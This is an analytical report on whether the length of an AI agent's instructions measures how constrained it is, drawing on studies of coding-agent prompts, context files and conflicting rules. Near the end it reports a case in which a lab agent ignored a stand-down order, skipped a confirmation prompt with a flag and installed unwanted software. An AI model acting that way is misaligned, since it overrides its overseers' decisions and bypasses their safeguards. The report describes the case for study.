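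A change in length can also hide most of the rewriting. Across all five agents, developers added 306,176 characters of instruction segments and removed 263,685, so the net gain of 42,491 is about a seventh of what they added. Some revisions change the agent's discretion but barely affect length. For many releases, Claude Code's developers told the model not to add comments to code unless the user asked for them. In a later version, they told it to match the density of comments in the existing code. This replaced a rule that left the model almost no choice with one that requires a judgment about each file.

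### What the developers wanted

A text's length is evidence of intended constraint only if its writers added words to limit the agent. Paixão and colleagues looked for the reasons developers gave for changing the instruction stack in the four agents with public source code. They used an AI agent to trace the changes to code submissions. Human reviewers checked 798 of these links and found 795 correct. The researchers then had a language model classify the reasons stated in the messages and discussions that accompanied those submissions.

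This produced 496 sets of changes, most of them pull requests (proposals to alter a program's code). The developers gave some reason in 90% of them, but explained the change to the instructions themselves in only 48%. In the other 42%, they explained only the accompanying software change, such as a new feature.

Of the 444 sets with a stated reason, the reason was the model's behaviour in 150, a new capability in 127, maintenance in 102, and safety or security in only 13. Of these 444 sets, 24 altered text on permissions and risky operations. The reason was the model's behaviour in 13 of those and safety in 2.

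Developers who want to change the model's behaviour often want to constrain it. For example, one change to Gemini CLI was meant to stop the agent from altering files when the user had only asked a question. About a third of the explained changes therefore fit the idea that developers add text to control the agent, although some of these may encourage an action instead of limiting one. Nearly as many add text because the agent has new capabilities. The records contain only the reasons developers chose to write down, and they don't cover Claude Code, whose source code is private.

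### Whose constraint the count measures

Almost all the text in these requests came from the agents' developers. The user's prompt made up less than 0.1% of each agent's latest request, but that share is a poor guide to ordinary use because the prompt was a test string of about 20 characters. A 500-word task description, at six characters per word including the space, would add 3,000 characters and make up about 4% of the request in Claude Code and 9% in OpenCode. In a real project, the team's context file would add more text, which might repeat or contradict the agent developer's.

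Published measurements of policy files are scarce. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of documents that a model uses to label conversations, one document for each category of harmful or unwanted content. The one on harassment has more than 300 lines, and the model reads all of it for every conversation. At an assumed 60 characters per line, 300 lines would be 18,000 characters, slightly more than Claude Code's entire instruction text. The writers aim to include a rule only if some borderline case would be undecidable without it. If they succeed, length should follow specificity more closely than it does in most texts. But these documents are for labeling conversations, and a shop's refund policy may be much shorter or much wordier.

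Published figures on the length of real task specifications are even harder to find, so the share of a request that users typically write is unknown. Anyone studying how tightly people direct their agents would have to collect those specifications from users.

The vendor's text can't be used to measure what the user wants. Suppose two companies use the same release of Claude Code, and one gives it a 50-word policy while the other gives it 2,000 words. If both count the whole request, the shared vendor text will make the two look similar. Huber and colleagues avoided a similar problem by counting only the new words in Medicaid bills.

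Even a vendor's prompt may contain text that someone else wrote. In June 2025, 87% of the segments in OpenCode's instruction text matched text in Claude Code, and later that year up to 90% matched text in Codex. Counting OpenCode's words then would have mostly measured how Anthropic or OpenAI wrote instructions. The count could still have been relevant to how much the written rules constrained OpenCode, because the copied rules applied to it too, but it was poor evidence of how much OpenCode's developers wanted to limit the agent. By August 2026, at least 95% of the segments in each agent's instructions appeared in no other agent's instructions.

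The labels inside a request don't reliably show who wrote the text either. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages marked as coming from the user, and both sometimes insert the reply "Got it. Thanks for the context!" as though the model had written it. A program that adds up all "user" messages would therefore attribute some of the developer's text to the user.

### Limits outside the prompt

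A complete count of the request still misses many of the limits on an agent. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes five layers of safety controls in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent:

1. Instructions in the prompt, such as a security policy and a rule to read a file before editing it.
2. Restrictions on which tools the model receives.
3. An approval system that can require a person's consent before an action.
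4. Checks inside the tools, including a list of dangerous command patterns to block.
5. Scripts written by the user that can stop a tool from running.

Only the instructions in the prompt add text in proportion to the rules they contain. Restricting the tools can make the request shorter. For example, OpenDev can only read files in planning mode, so the model doesn't receive the definitions of tools that change them. The request is then shorter although the agent can do less, contrary to the length claim.

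Claude Code has similar controls. Users can set rules for which tools it may use and when it must ask first. In auto mode, a classifier answers most of these permission requests instead of the user. Any instructions the classifier receives are sent in separate requests, so a capture of the main model's first request doesn't include them.

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, treats written instructions as advice, but treats permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation as enforced limits. On this view, a prohibition in a context file records what the company wants, while the same prohibition in centrally managed settings is a control that users can't remove. Written instructions still have some effect, since models follow many of them. But the distinction explains why a careful company might have a very short policy file, with its strictest rules in the settings.

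### Behaviour from training

Training also limits what an agent does, and some companies publish documents describing the behaviour they want from their agents. Anthropic calls its document for the Claude models a constitution. The first version, from 2022, had fewer than 350 words, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). Computerworld's *Anthropic's Claude AI gets a new constitution embedding safety and ethics* puts the 2023 version at 2,700 words and the January 2026 version at 23,000 words on 84 pages. Jankowski (2026), in *I read the Claude Constitution so you don't have to*, gives the same figures for the 2026 version. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at more than 35,000 tokens, over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

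Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so its words don't appear in Claude Code's request. At six characters per word, Claude Code's instruction text has about 2,800 words, roughly an eighth of the constitution's length. Adding the two lengths would make little sense, because training doesn't turn each sentence of the constitution into a rule the model must obey.

The constitution's history is also evidence against the claim that longer instructions leave less discretion. The 2026 text is about 8.5 times as long as the 2023 text, but *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved from fixed rules towards principles and reasons. A longer explanation of why a principle matters can be meant to help the model use its judgment in situations that no rule covers. The 2026 text still contains some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make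 biological weapons.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits and removed outdated guidance for older models. The notes don't give the document's length, so a researcher who needs it should count a dated copy.

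What a prompt needs to contain also depends on the model's training. Anthropic changed a system prompt to make Claude Opus 4.7 less verbose, which another model might not have needed. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations measure how well the agent codes, so they can't show whether it had a wider range of choices. One model's prompt may be shorter than another's simply because the model already behaves as the developer wants.

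Trained behaviour is therefore less of a problem when two prompts go to the same model, because the training is the same for both. It is a serious problem when comparing Claude Code with OpenCode. Paixão and colleagues ran Claude Code with its default model and OpenCode with GPT-5, so the two agents differed in training as well as in text.

### Choosing and reporting the text

A workable rule is to count the text written by the person or organisation whose constraint is in question, and to keep everything else that limits the agent the same. Three common questions lead to different choices:

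| Question | Text to count | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| How tightly does a user direct a job? | Task specification | Agent release, model, settings, policy and context files |
| How much does an organisation limit its agent in writing? | Policy files, context files and any system prompt it wrote | Agent release, model, permission settings, kind of job |
| How much does a vendor limit its agent in writing? | Instruction text and tool definitions, as separate totals | Model, available tools, permission settings |

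If the agents differ in something that should have stayed the same, a difference in instruction length is weak evidence that one agent is more constrained than the other. The researcher should report what differed and, where possible, repeat the comparison with that difference removed.

Paixão and colleagues recommend that researchers report the exact agent release, the model's configuration, the project's own instructions and which capabilities were switched on, and that they keep a copy of the captured text. A report that measures length also needs to give the unit, the size of each part and how the researcher obtained the text. Connected tools matter because the definitions of 50 tools can take up 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, by Anthropic's estimate.

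For the latest Claude Code release in the study, such an entry could read: "Release 2.1.243, default model and settings, empty folder, first request, sent to a redirected address. 74,078 characters: system prompt 9,517, other messages and technical fields 7,215, definitions of 20 tools 57,346." Readers could then subtract the tool definitions if they think those don't belong in the count, or repeat the measurement without the redirect if they suspect it inflated the total.

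## Separating rules from facts, repetition and boilerplate

After choosing the right text, a researcher still has to decide what to count in it, because a word count doesn't distinguish between kinds of sentence. Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, criticise length as a measure of discretion in statutes partly because boilerplate adds as much to the total as text with legal force. They count legal provisions instead of words.

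Agent instructions also contain much besides rules. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) collected the main context files of popular, active projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used language models to split them into 341,852 statements and label each one. In the average project, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% were descriptions and 17.6% were references, such as commands or pointers to other files. The median project had 818 words of instructions, and counting all of them as constraints would overstate how tightly its developers had limited the agent.

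### The labelling procedure

The procedure below adapts these ideas to texts for AI agents. It isn't an established method.

1. Split the text into sentences. Split a sentence again if it makes several demands that the agent could obey or break separately.
2. Label each piece by what it does. A rule requires, forbids or limits an action, a permission allows one, and a fact does neither.
3. Mark a piece as repetition if it adds nothing to an earlier piece, even if the wording differs.
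4. Mark a piece as boilerplate if it is standard text from other documents that nobody decided on for this case.
5. Count each rule once, leaving out repetitions, and give the number of boilerplate rules separately.

Boilerplate rules need their own total because they count differently toward written and intended constraint. A standard ban on sharing personal data limits the agent as much as one the shop wrote itself, but it is weaker evidence of what the shop wanted. Repeating a rule, such as the refund cap, forbids nothing new, but it probably means the writer cares about it.

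Identifying boilerplate requires comparing documents. Zarzycki searched for paragraphs that appear word for word in the files of at least two other owners, and found them in 3.4% of projects. This search misses reworded boilerplate, so the true share is probably higher.

### A refund policy of 120 words

Suppose the shop with the refund agent has a policy file of 13 sentences:

| Sentence | Words | Label | New rules |
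|---|---|---|---|
| Our customers are at the heart of everything we do. | 10 | Boilerplate | 0 |
| The shop sells phones, chargers and cases in twelve countries. | 10 | Fact | 0 |
| Each order has a number that begins with two letters. | 10 | Fact | 0 |
| Refund no more than $50 per order. | 7 | Rule | 1 |
| Check the delivery date before you offer a refund. | 9 | Rule | 1 |
| Do not refund orders delivered more than 30 days ago. | 10 | Rule | 1 |
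| If the item arrived damaged, you may refund up to $150. | 11 | Permission | 0 |
| You may also send a replacement. | 6 | Permission | 0 |
| Most damage happens during shipping, and the courier pays for it. | 11 | Fact | 0 |
| Greet the customer by name and apologise once. | 8 | Two rules | 2 |
| Remember that an ordinary refund must never exceed $50. | 9 | Repetition | 0 |
| Never share a customer's personal data with third parties. | 9 | Boilerplate rule | 1 |
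| Contact the policy team with any questions about this document. | 10 | Boilerplate | 0 |
| **Total** | **120** | | **6** |

The file has 120 words but only six rules, or five without the boilerplate one. The sentences containing those six rules total 43 words, about 36% of the file. If the shop deleted the facts, the repetition and the two boilerplate sentences that contain no rule, the file would shrink to 60 words. The agent would have no more discretion, unless it needed one of the facts to apply a rule.

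Permissions make a text longer while giving the agent more discretion. Suppose a customer wants a refund on a $200 order for a phone that arrived damaged last week. The 11-word permission for damaged items raises the refund limit from $50 to $150. The agent may then choose from 151 of the 201 whole-dollar amounts instead of 51, which lowers the constraint (the share of amounts ruled out) from about 0.75 to 0.25.

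Some permissions change nothing, and the sentence about replacements matters only if the agent would otherwise have had to refuse or ask someone. The word "may" also doesn't always signal a permission. "You may send refunds only to the original card" forbids every other refund method, so it counts as a rule. Subtracting permissions from rules wouldn't produce a better score, because one permission can cancel several rules or none, so it is safer to report the two counts side by side.

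A rule count also gives every rule the same weight. If the shop delivered an undamaged $200 order 40 days ago, the 30-day limit leaves only a refund of $0, a constraint of about 0.995. The instruction to greet the customer by name leaves all 201 amounts available but counts just as much. Huber and Shipan thought procedural language constrains officials less than language about the policy itself. On that view, the instruction to check the delivery date should also count less than the 30-day limit. A researcher could weight the rules, but would then have to judge which actions matter, as with the constraint formula.

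### How reliable the labels are

Labelling by hand takes time, so Vannoni and colleagues wrote a program to label statutes. It identifies the subject and verb of each sentence and applies fixed rules. "The Governor shall act" is a delegation, "the Governor shall not act" is a constraint, and "the Governor may act" is a permission. Across more than 150 European legislative acts, the program's counts explained 44% of the variation in a human coder's counts of delegations but only 6% of the variation in constraints. The researchers suggest that coding constraints in European law may be subjective. If so, people may also disagree when they label agent instructions.

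The program wouldn't transfer well to system prompts or context files. Vannoni and colleagues warn that it depends on legal language, in which "will" and "can" assign duties or grant permissions. In ordinary prose these words often describe the future or an ability, as in "the build will take ten minutes". Agent instructions also rely on plain commands such as "Run the tests before committing", which contains none of the words the program looks for. Zarzycki found that the most common form of directive has no marker such as "must" or "never".

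Another problem is that Vannoni and colleagues add up all types of provision, including permissions, and read a higher total as less discretion. Their estimates imply that state laws contained about 15% more provisions after American states introduced merit systems, which made officials more independent of politicians. This fits the theory that legislators write more detail when they have less control over officials. But permissions increased along with constraints, and passing more laws also raises the total.

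Language models can label ordinary prose, but they make mistakes. In a check based on 60 statements, the models agreed with Zarzycki's labels 82% to 83% of the time on whether a statement was a description or a rule. They agreed with him on its subject only 43% to 50% of the time, although they agreed with each other much more often. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. A more convincing check is for two people to label a sample independently and report how often they agree with each other and with the model.

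### Doubling a prompt by copying it

Copying the whole refund policy below itself would produce a file of 240 words that still has six rules. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, did something similar to a real system prompt. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in which a model must call tools correctly over several turns of a conversation. To separate the effect of length from that of content, they compared four prompts:

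| Prompt | Average input, in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 | 22.9 |
| Default, copied once | 452 | 23.6 |
| Stronger, with two added instructions | 302 | 36.0 |
| Stronger, with all four added instructions | 448 | 37.5 |

Copying nearly doubled the input but raised the score by only 0.7 points. The prompt with two added instructions was a third shorter than the copied one and scored 12.4 points higher. One instruction tells the model to give a short summary and stop once it has met the request, and the other tells it to check each tool's description and supply the arguments in the required form.

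Liu and colleagues ran each prompt only once, and they had found that scores on this part of the test can vary by up to about 3% between runs with different random seeds. The gain from copying and the difference between two instructions and four are both well within that range, but the jump to 36.0 is far outside it. However, the full version of the stronger prompt also changes the format required for tool calls, so the added instructions may not be the only cause of the improvement.

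The score measures success at the tasks, not discretion. The default prompt forbids any text besides the tool calls, while the stronger prompts ask for a written summary at the end. The stronger prompts therefore add some rules and remove another, and we can't tell from the score whether they permit more actions or fewer overall. Copying instructions adds no written constraint by definition, because the same actions satisfy one copy or two. In the experiment, the extra length also made little difference to one small model's performance, though a different model might pay more attention to a rule that appears twice.

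### Longer files for some tools

Differences in file length between coding agents are weak evidence that some developers control their agents more tightly than others. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 2,303 context files from 1,925 projects. The median length was 535 words for GitHub Copilot, 485 for Claude Code and 335.5 for Codex, but the distributions overlap a good deal. By the researchers' measure of effect size, a randomly chosen Copilot or Claude Code file would be longer than a randomly chosen Codex file only about 60% of the time.

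The method of counting words affects how these figures compare with others. Every unbroken run of letters, digits and underscores counts as a word, so the file path "src/core/lib" is three words. It would be one word under the definition used for the refund policy, in which spaces separate words.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to custom, such as how each tool's makers recommend using these files. They reject the explanation that harder tasks need longer instructions, because Codex had the shortest files but the code written with it was the most complex by their measure. But Codex also produced fewer lines of code than the other two, so smaller jobs could account for part of the difference. The Copilot projects were also typically older when they adopted a context file. Custom is a plausible explanation, but the researchers reached it by elimination and didn't measure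 it directly.

The subjects of the files give it some support. Two people labelled 332 of the files by hand, and a third settled their disagreements. Instructions on testing appeared in 75.9% of the files, details of how to write the code in 70.8%, the structure of the software in 68.1% and the development process in 65.1%. These shares were similar for all three tools, so one large extra subject doesn't explain the length of the longer files. Those files could still contain more rules on each subject, but the labels can't show this because they record what a passage is about, not whether it limits the agent. For example, one passage on software structure lists the parts of a program and also requires new business logic to go into a particular folder.

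Only 14.8% of the labelled files covered security and 14.5% covered performance, so a long file may place no written limits on an agent's choices about security. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues point out that developers may handle security elsewhere, for instance through code review or automatic scanners. Researchers should count the rules on subjects such as security separately instead of inferring them from total length.

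The difference between tools is thus poor evidence that Codex users leave their agent more discretion. Comparing rule counts within the same project would be more informative, because the team and the code would be the same. Zarzycki found 598 projects that keep both an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md with its own content. In most projects with both files, one points to the other, so a file's name no longer reliably identifies the tool it is for.

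### Common faults in context files

Even a careful rule count can overstate or understate what a file adds to an agent's limits. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) listed six common faults based on 14 articles about how to write such files, then looked for them in 100 AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files from popular projects. A language model flagged possible cases of four faults, and one of the researchers checked them. They identified the other two using a simple threshold.

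| Fault | Meaning | Files flagged | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Rules that automatic code checkers already enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | Excessive length, set at 200 lines or more | 42 | Threshold only |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare tasks in a file the agent always reads | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Instructions that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
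| Init fossilization | A generated file that nobody reviewed or updated | 24 | Threshold only |
| Blind reference | A pointer to a document without an explanation of its purpose | 16 | 14 |

The model flagged many false conflicts, and finding real ones requires a separate method. Lint leakage, in which an instruction file repeats rules that software already enforces, is the most common fault and distorts a rule count the most. One project's file limited lines of code to 80 characters and prescribed how to name functions. If a formatting program already enforces such rules, writing them down raises the count without further constraining the agent. Researchers who want to measure what the text itself contributes should therefore check which rules the project's software already enforces.

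Skill leakage inflates the count for most tasks. The file for a program that runs virtual machines included five requirements for adding a new operating system, which don't limit an agent that is fixing an unrelated fault. Counting only the rules that apply to the task would exclude them. Blind references lower the count, because a short pointer may lead the agent to a long document whose rules aren't counted.

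### Rules that a model wrote

Many coding agents have a command, usually called "/init", that makes the agent inspect the project and draft a context file. In Codex, the command prompts the agent to concisely summarize the project's structure, build and test commands, naming conventions and requirements for submitting changes. A developer can therefore get several hundred words of instructions without writing any of them.

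The developer puts almost no effort into these words, so their number is weak evidence of how much the developer meant to constrain the agent. The developer may not have thought about any of the rules. For instance, if all existing functions have comments, the agent might write a rule requiring them, even though nobody on the team would object to a function without one.

Generated files are common, but estimates of how often people leave them unchanged are uncertain. dos Santos and colleagues counted a file as fossilized if only one commit (a saved set of changes) in the project's history touched it. All 24 projects with such a file remained active after adding it, so inactivity doesn't explain the lack of changes. But a single commit doesn't show that a model wrote the file or that nobody read it, because a developer could have written it by hand or corrected a generated draft before committing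 it.

Zarzycki searched the text for traces of the generator, such as the opening line that Claude Code's command produces, and found a match in 15.8% of projects with context files. This mostly detects Claude Code's generator, since other tools leave weaker traces or none. Of the projects with a match, 82.4% had edited their instructions after creating them, compared with 81.7% of those without, though some of these edits may also have come from an AI.

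A person who reads a generated draft and keeps it has adopted its rules, much as a manager adopts a policy that an assistant drafted. If developers usually reviewed these drafts carefully, length would keep some of its value as evidence. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed agent instruction files. About a third showed explicit signs that an AI had written or helped to write the change. The researchers count a review as substantive if at least one comment evaluates the change to the instructions, and roughly 72% of all the requests received no such review.

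This figure is an indirect measure of how often people adopt text without reading it. The sample excludes requests that received no comments from anyone other than the author, which probably makes the share without substantive review too low. But a reviewer who read every line and approved it without comment counts as having given no substantive review, and authors may have checked the generated text themselves before submitting it.

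AI systems also do some of the reviewing. In 148 cases, an AI wrote or helped to write the change and was also the only reviewer. Yang and colleagues tested three coding agents as reviewers, and the agents raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised about the same changes. They tended to miss doubts about whether an instruction was necessary, correct or up to date. A reviewer would need to ask whether a rule is necessary to turn a model's suggestion into the team's decision, so an AI's approval adds little evidence that anyone wanted the rule.

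Generated rules still count towards written constraint, and they can affect behaviour. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared coding agents given generated context files with agents given none. The generated files increased the average number of steps per task and raised costs by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on another, without a significant effect on success. The paper also reports that agents generally follow the instructions in context files.

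On 138 tasks from 12 projects, agents solved more with the files that developers had committed than with generated ones (p = 0.038). This was one of four comparisons and would not remain significant after a standard correction for that number, so it is only weak evidence that people select more useful instructions than a model does. It also measures success, so it can't show which files left the agent more discretion.

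If a file began as a generated draft, people's edits are better evidence of what they wanted than its total length. If the history contains the original draft, a researcher can compare it with the current version and leave out edits that carry an AI's signature. Suppose a team starts with 500 generated words, deletes 60 and adds 30. The current file has 470 words, but only the 90 deleted or added words show where someone on the team disagreed with the model or wanted something more. Only the team could say whether it carefully approved the 440 generated words it kept or paid them no attention.

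## Finding rules that contradict each other

A count of only the rules treats each one as a limit on the agent, but a new rule can contradict an old one and give the agent more discretion. Suppose the shop's whole text is the seven-word cap, "Refund no more than $50 per order", and the shop then adds "Refund at least $100 when an item arrives damaged." For a damaged item on a $200 order, no amount satisfies both rules. The constraint formula gives a score of 1, which indicates a faulty text. The agent still has to act, so it chooses which rule to break. If it breaks only one, it can refund anything from $0 to $50 or from $100 to $200, which is 152 of the 201 whole-dollar amounts, compared with 51 under the cap alone.

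Stating which rule takes precedence removes the problem. The last column applies the constraint formula to the amounts left. In the second row, it counts every amount that breaks only one rule as available.

| Text | Words | Amounts left | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 7 | 51 | 0.75 |
| Cap and damage rule | 16 | 152 | 0.24 |
| Both, plus "The $50 cap overrides every other rule" | 23 | 51 | 0.75 |
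| Both, plus "The damage rule overrides every other rule" | 23 | 101 | 0.50 |

As the text grows from 7 to 16 to 23 words, the agent's freedom increases and then shrinks. The two longest texts are the same length but leave the agent different ranges of action.

Writers can also narrow one of the rules. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a coding rule that required the program to close every resource of a certain type after use, and another that forbade closing network clients from a shared pool. The developers noticed the clash during a code review and added words to limit the scope of the first rule, so that the agent could obey both.

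### When the order is silent

Orders of precedence for AI systems often rank the sources of instructions instead of individual rules. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes sample wording that puts system instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. This doesn't help the shop, because its two rules are in the same policy file. Another version tells a model that can't resolve a conflict not to comply with the lower-priority request, and to ask for clarification or state the limitation. Neither of the shop's rules ranks lower, so the agent can only ask or state the limitation. If it asks a manager, it no longer chooses the amount itself.

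Readers can also disagree about whether the rules conflict. Someone might read the damage rule as an exception to the cap because it covers a narrower case. The agent could then pay any of 101 amounts without breaking a rule, and neither rule would need priority over the other.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions if they aren't ranked. But the choice can follow a pattern. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) tasks with mutually exclusive instructions, such as two ways of capitalising the same field name. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share was only 23% to 63%. A writer who puts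 two contradictory rules in one file may therefore unintentionally give priority to the first.

Laddha and colleagues also tested explicit rankings by giving each instruction a priority number. Rankings helped some models a great deal, especially when the models reasoned before answering, but no model followed the ranking in 95% of usable replies, even with only two priority levels. The instructions were mostly single lines written for the test, and the study didn't include the leading commercial models. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, likewise reports only moderate accuracy at resolving conflicts. Ranking instructions settles what the text permits when they conflict, but the agent may still not follow the ranking.

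Users may never learn that the agent dropped an instruction. Laddha and colleagues found by keyword search that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether the roles were compatible. Only 22% of their ordinary answers stated the conflict explicitly, and another 36% mentioned some tension.

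The models took one side in 45% of the answers and compromised in 30%. In the buyer and seller case, 48% of answers took the buyer's side and 14% took the seller's. Roles are less specific than rules, so these percentages may not apply to a refund policy. Compromise could be worse there, because a $75 refund would break both of the shop's rules.

### An audit of three coding agents

In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) searched the system prompts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI for instructions that interfere with each other. He published the audit in March and corrected parts of it in October.

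For Claude Code, he divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and by whether it required, forbade, advised or informed. He then compared blocks on the same topic, looking for five kinds of problem, such as one block requiring what another forbids. Restricting the search to related blocks reduced about 15,680 possible checks to between 100 and 200 relevant pairs. He found 21 problems:

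| Problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 4 | General instructions require a to-do tool that the instructions for saving code forbid |
| Overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in a general section and in two tool descriptions |
| Unclear priority | 2 | Advice to run steps in parallel coexists with a fixed order of steps for saving code |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, while a general rule forbids editing files through the command line |

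TodoWrite is a tool that lists the agent's remaining tasks. Two passages in the prompt required the model to use it always or very frequently. Two others, on saving changes to the code and on proposing them to other developers, forbade its use. Each of the first two passages conflicts with each of the other two, making four contradictions. All four have the same cause, and adding one exception wherever the prompt requires the tool would remove them.

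Mason argues that a model saving code must break one instruction or the other. But the prohibitions apply to two specific jobs, so a model could read them as exceptions to the general requirement. He labelled only the prompt and didn't run the agent, so the audit can't show which reading Claude Code followed.

Most of the overlaps repeat a rule without adding a new limit, but they could become contradictions if someone edits one copy and forgets the rest. In the planning-mode example, two restrictions together leave the agent no permitted way to edit a file, so they constrain it more than either does alone.

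Gemini CLI's prompt was about a third as long as Claude Code's, but Mason reports a contradiction there too. One rule required the agent to write a sentence of explanation before every tool use. Another limited output to fewer than three lines and prohibited routine narration of tool use. The agent can't obey both on a job that needs several tools.

### Do longer prompts conflict more?

Mason also asked a series of language models to note anything interesting in each prompt. He gave each model the earlier models' findings and told it not to repeat them. The table gives the number of findings and, in brackets, the rate per 1,000 characters, calculated from his figures.

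| Passes included | Claude Code, 78,000 characters | Codex CLI, 22,000 characters | Gemini CLI, 27,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 116 (1.49) | 15 (0.68) | 21 (0.78) |
| First two | 30 (0.38) | 15 (0.68) | 17 (0.63) |
| First three | 44 (0.56) | No third pass | 21 (0.78) |

Claude Code's prompt, the longest of the three, has about twice the rate of the others when all passes are counted. But ten models read it, compared with two for Codex CLI's prompt and three for Gemini CLI's. When the number of passes is equal, Claude Code's prompt has the lowest rate.

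Giving each prompt the same number of passes doesn't make the comparison fair either. A model asked for interesting points may list ten or twenty regardless of the text's length, which would lower the rate for long prompts. The models and the material also differed between prompts. Claude Code's text included more than 15 tool definitions, while the other two were mostly instructions on behaviour. The findings also aren't all conflicts. The models rated 34 of the 116 on Claude Code only "curious", the lowest of four levels.

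Mason's corrections weaken the comparison further. He had written that each search ended only when three models in a row saw no point in continuing, but he applied this rule only to Claude Code and stopped the other two searches at the first such vote. For Claude Code, the ninth model found 14 more points after the eighth had voted to stop, so the shorter prompts may well contain problems that a longer search would have found.

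He had also claimed that human review and agreement between models guarded against invented findings. He now acknowledges that nobody recorded a verdict on each finding, and that models told not to repeat each other can't confirm each other's results. It is therefore unknown how many of the 152 findings are real. His claim that different models discover different kinds of problem is now a hypothesis, because telling a single model not to repeat earlier findings would produce the same variety.

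The 100 context files that dos Santos and colleagues examined allow a better comparison, because every file went through the same search. Of the 42 files with at least 200 lines, 13 had a confirmed conflict, compared with 3 of the 58 shorter ones. Those counts work out to 31% and 5%. One file gave two locations for new components, one folder in its guidelines and a different folder in its instructions for creating them.

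Longer files would contain more conflicts even if their writers were equally careful, because the number of pairs of rules grows faster than the number of rules. Twenty rules form 190 pairs that could conflict, and 100 rules form 4,950. The language model may also have failed to flag some conflicts. Even so, the result counts against treating length as a measure of constraint, because the longest files were the most likely to leave the agent a choice that nobody meant to give it.

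### An agent that was told to stand down

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an agent that had conflicting instructions and could run any command. The agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations for a university laboratory. Its guidelines included instructions to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". These instructions had no enforced order of priority, and none of them covered installing software.

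The agent once recommended installing a developer tool immediately. A second agent, which reviewed its work, objected, and the head of the laboratory agreed to wait. The second agent told the first to stand down, and the first acknowledged the message. Six hours later, the head of the laboratory forwarded a social media thread about the same tool for discussion. The first agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem with the laboratory's software. The head of the laboratory replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the tool "with your approval" and started at once.

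The first attempt stopped at a confirmation prompt, so the agent reran the command with an option that skips such prompts. This installed 107 unwanted components and overwrote the list of the agent's 17 original skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried unsuccessfully to run a command that needs administrator rights. The head of the laboratory stopped the agent about twelve minutes after the conversation began.

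Cuadros and Maiga call this a directive weighting error, meaning that a general encouragement to act outweighed a specific prohibition. The two didn't strictly contradict each other, because the agent could have been resourceful without installing that particular tool. The stand-down instruction was more specific and more recent, so it should have taken priority. The encouragement to act made it easier to set aside a clear prohibition that no technical limit enforced.

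It is unclear how much the wording contributed, because the agent had also favoured the tool from the start, had unrestricted access to the command line and received an ambiguous reply. Cuadros and Maiga say they can't separate these causes or tell how common such failures are from a single case, and the corresponding author built the system and took part in the events. They recommend enforcing important refusals in software, because an agent may give other text more weight than a message in the conversation.

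### Instruction files that no longer match the code

A rule can also conflict with the project it describes. A team might switch its program from printing messages to recording them in a log, but not remove the old printing instruction from its context file. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects with such mismatches. They asked Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each. Every feature required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's.

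The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code reported the mismatch in 79 of 80 runs, far more often than the models in the studies of conflicting instructions did, but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI reported it in 2 of 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

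Agents that followed the file obeyed the only instruction they had on the matter. Xu and Wu attribute the result to how agents receive the two sources. The context file arrives as an instruction, whereas the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give lower priority as a protection against malicious text. The file did not specify whether its conventions applied to old code as well as new, and Codex CLI sometimes treated them as applying to both.

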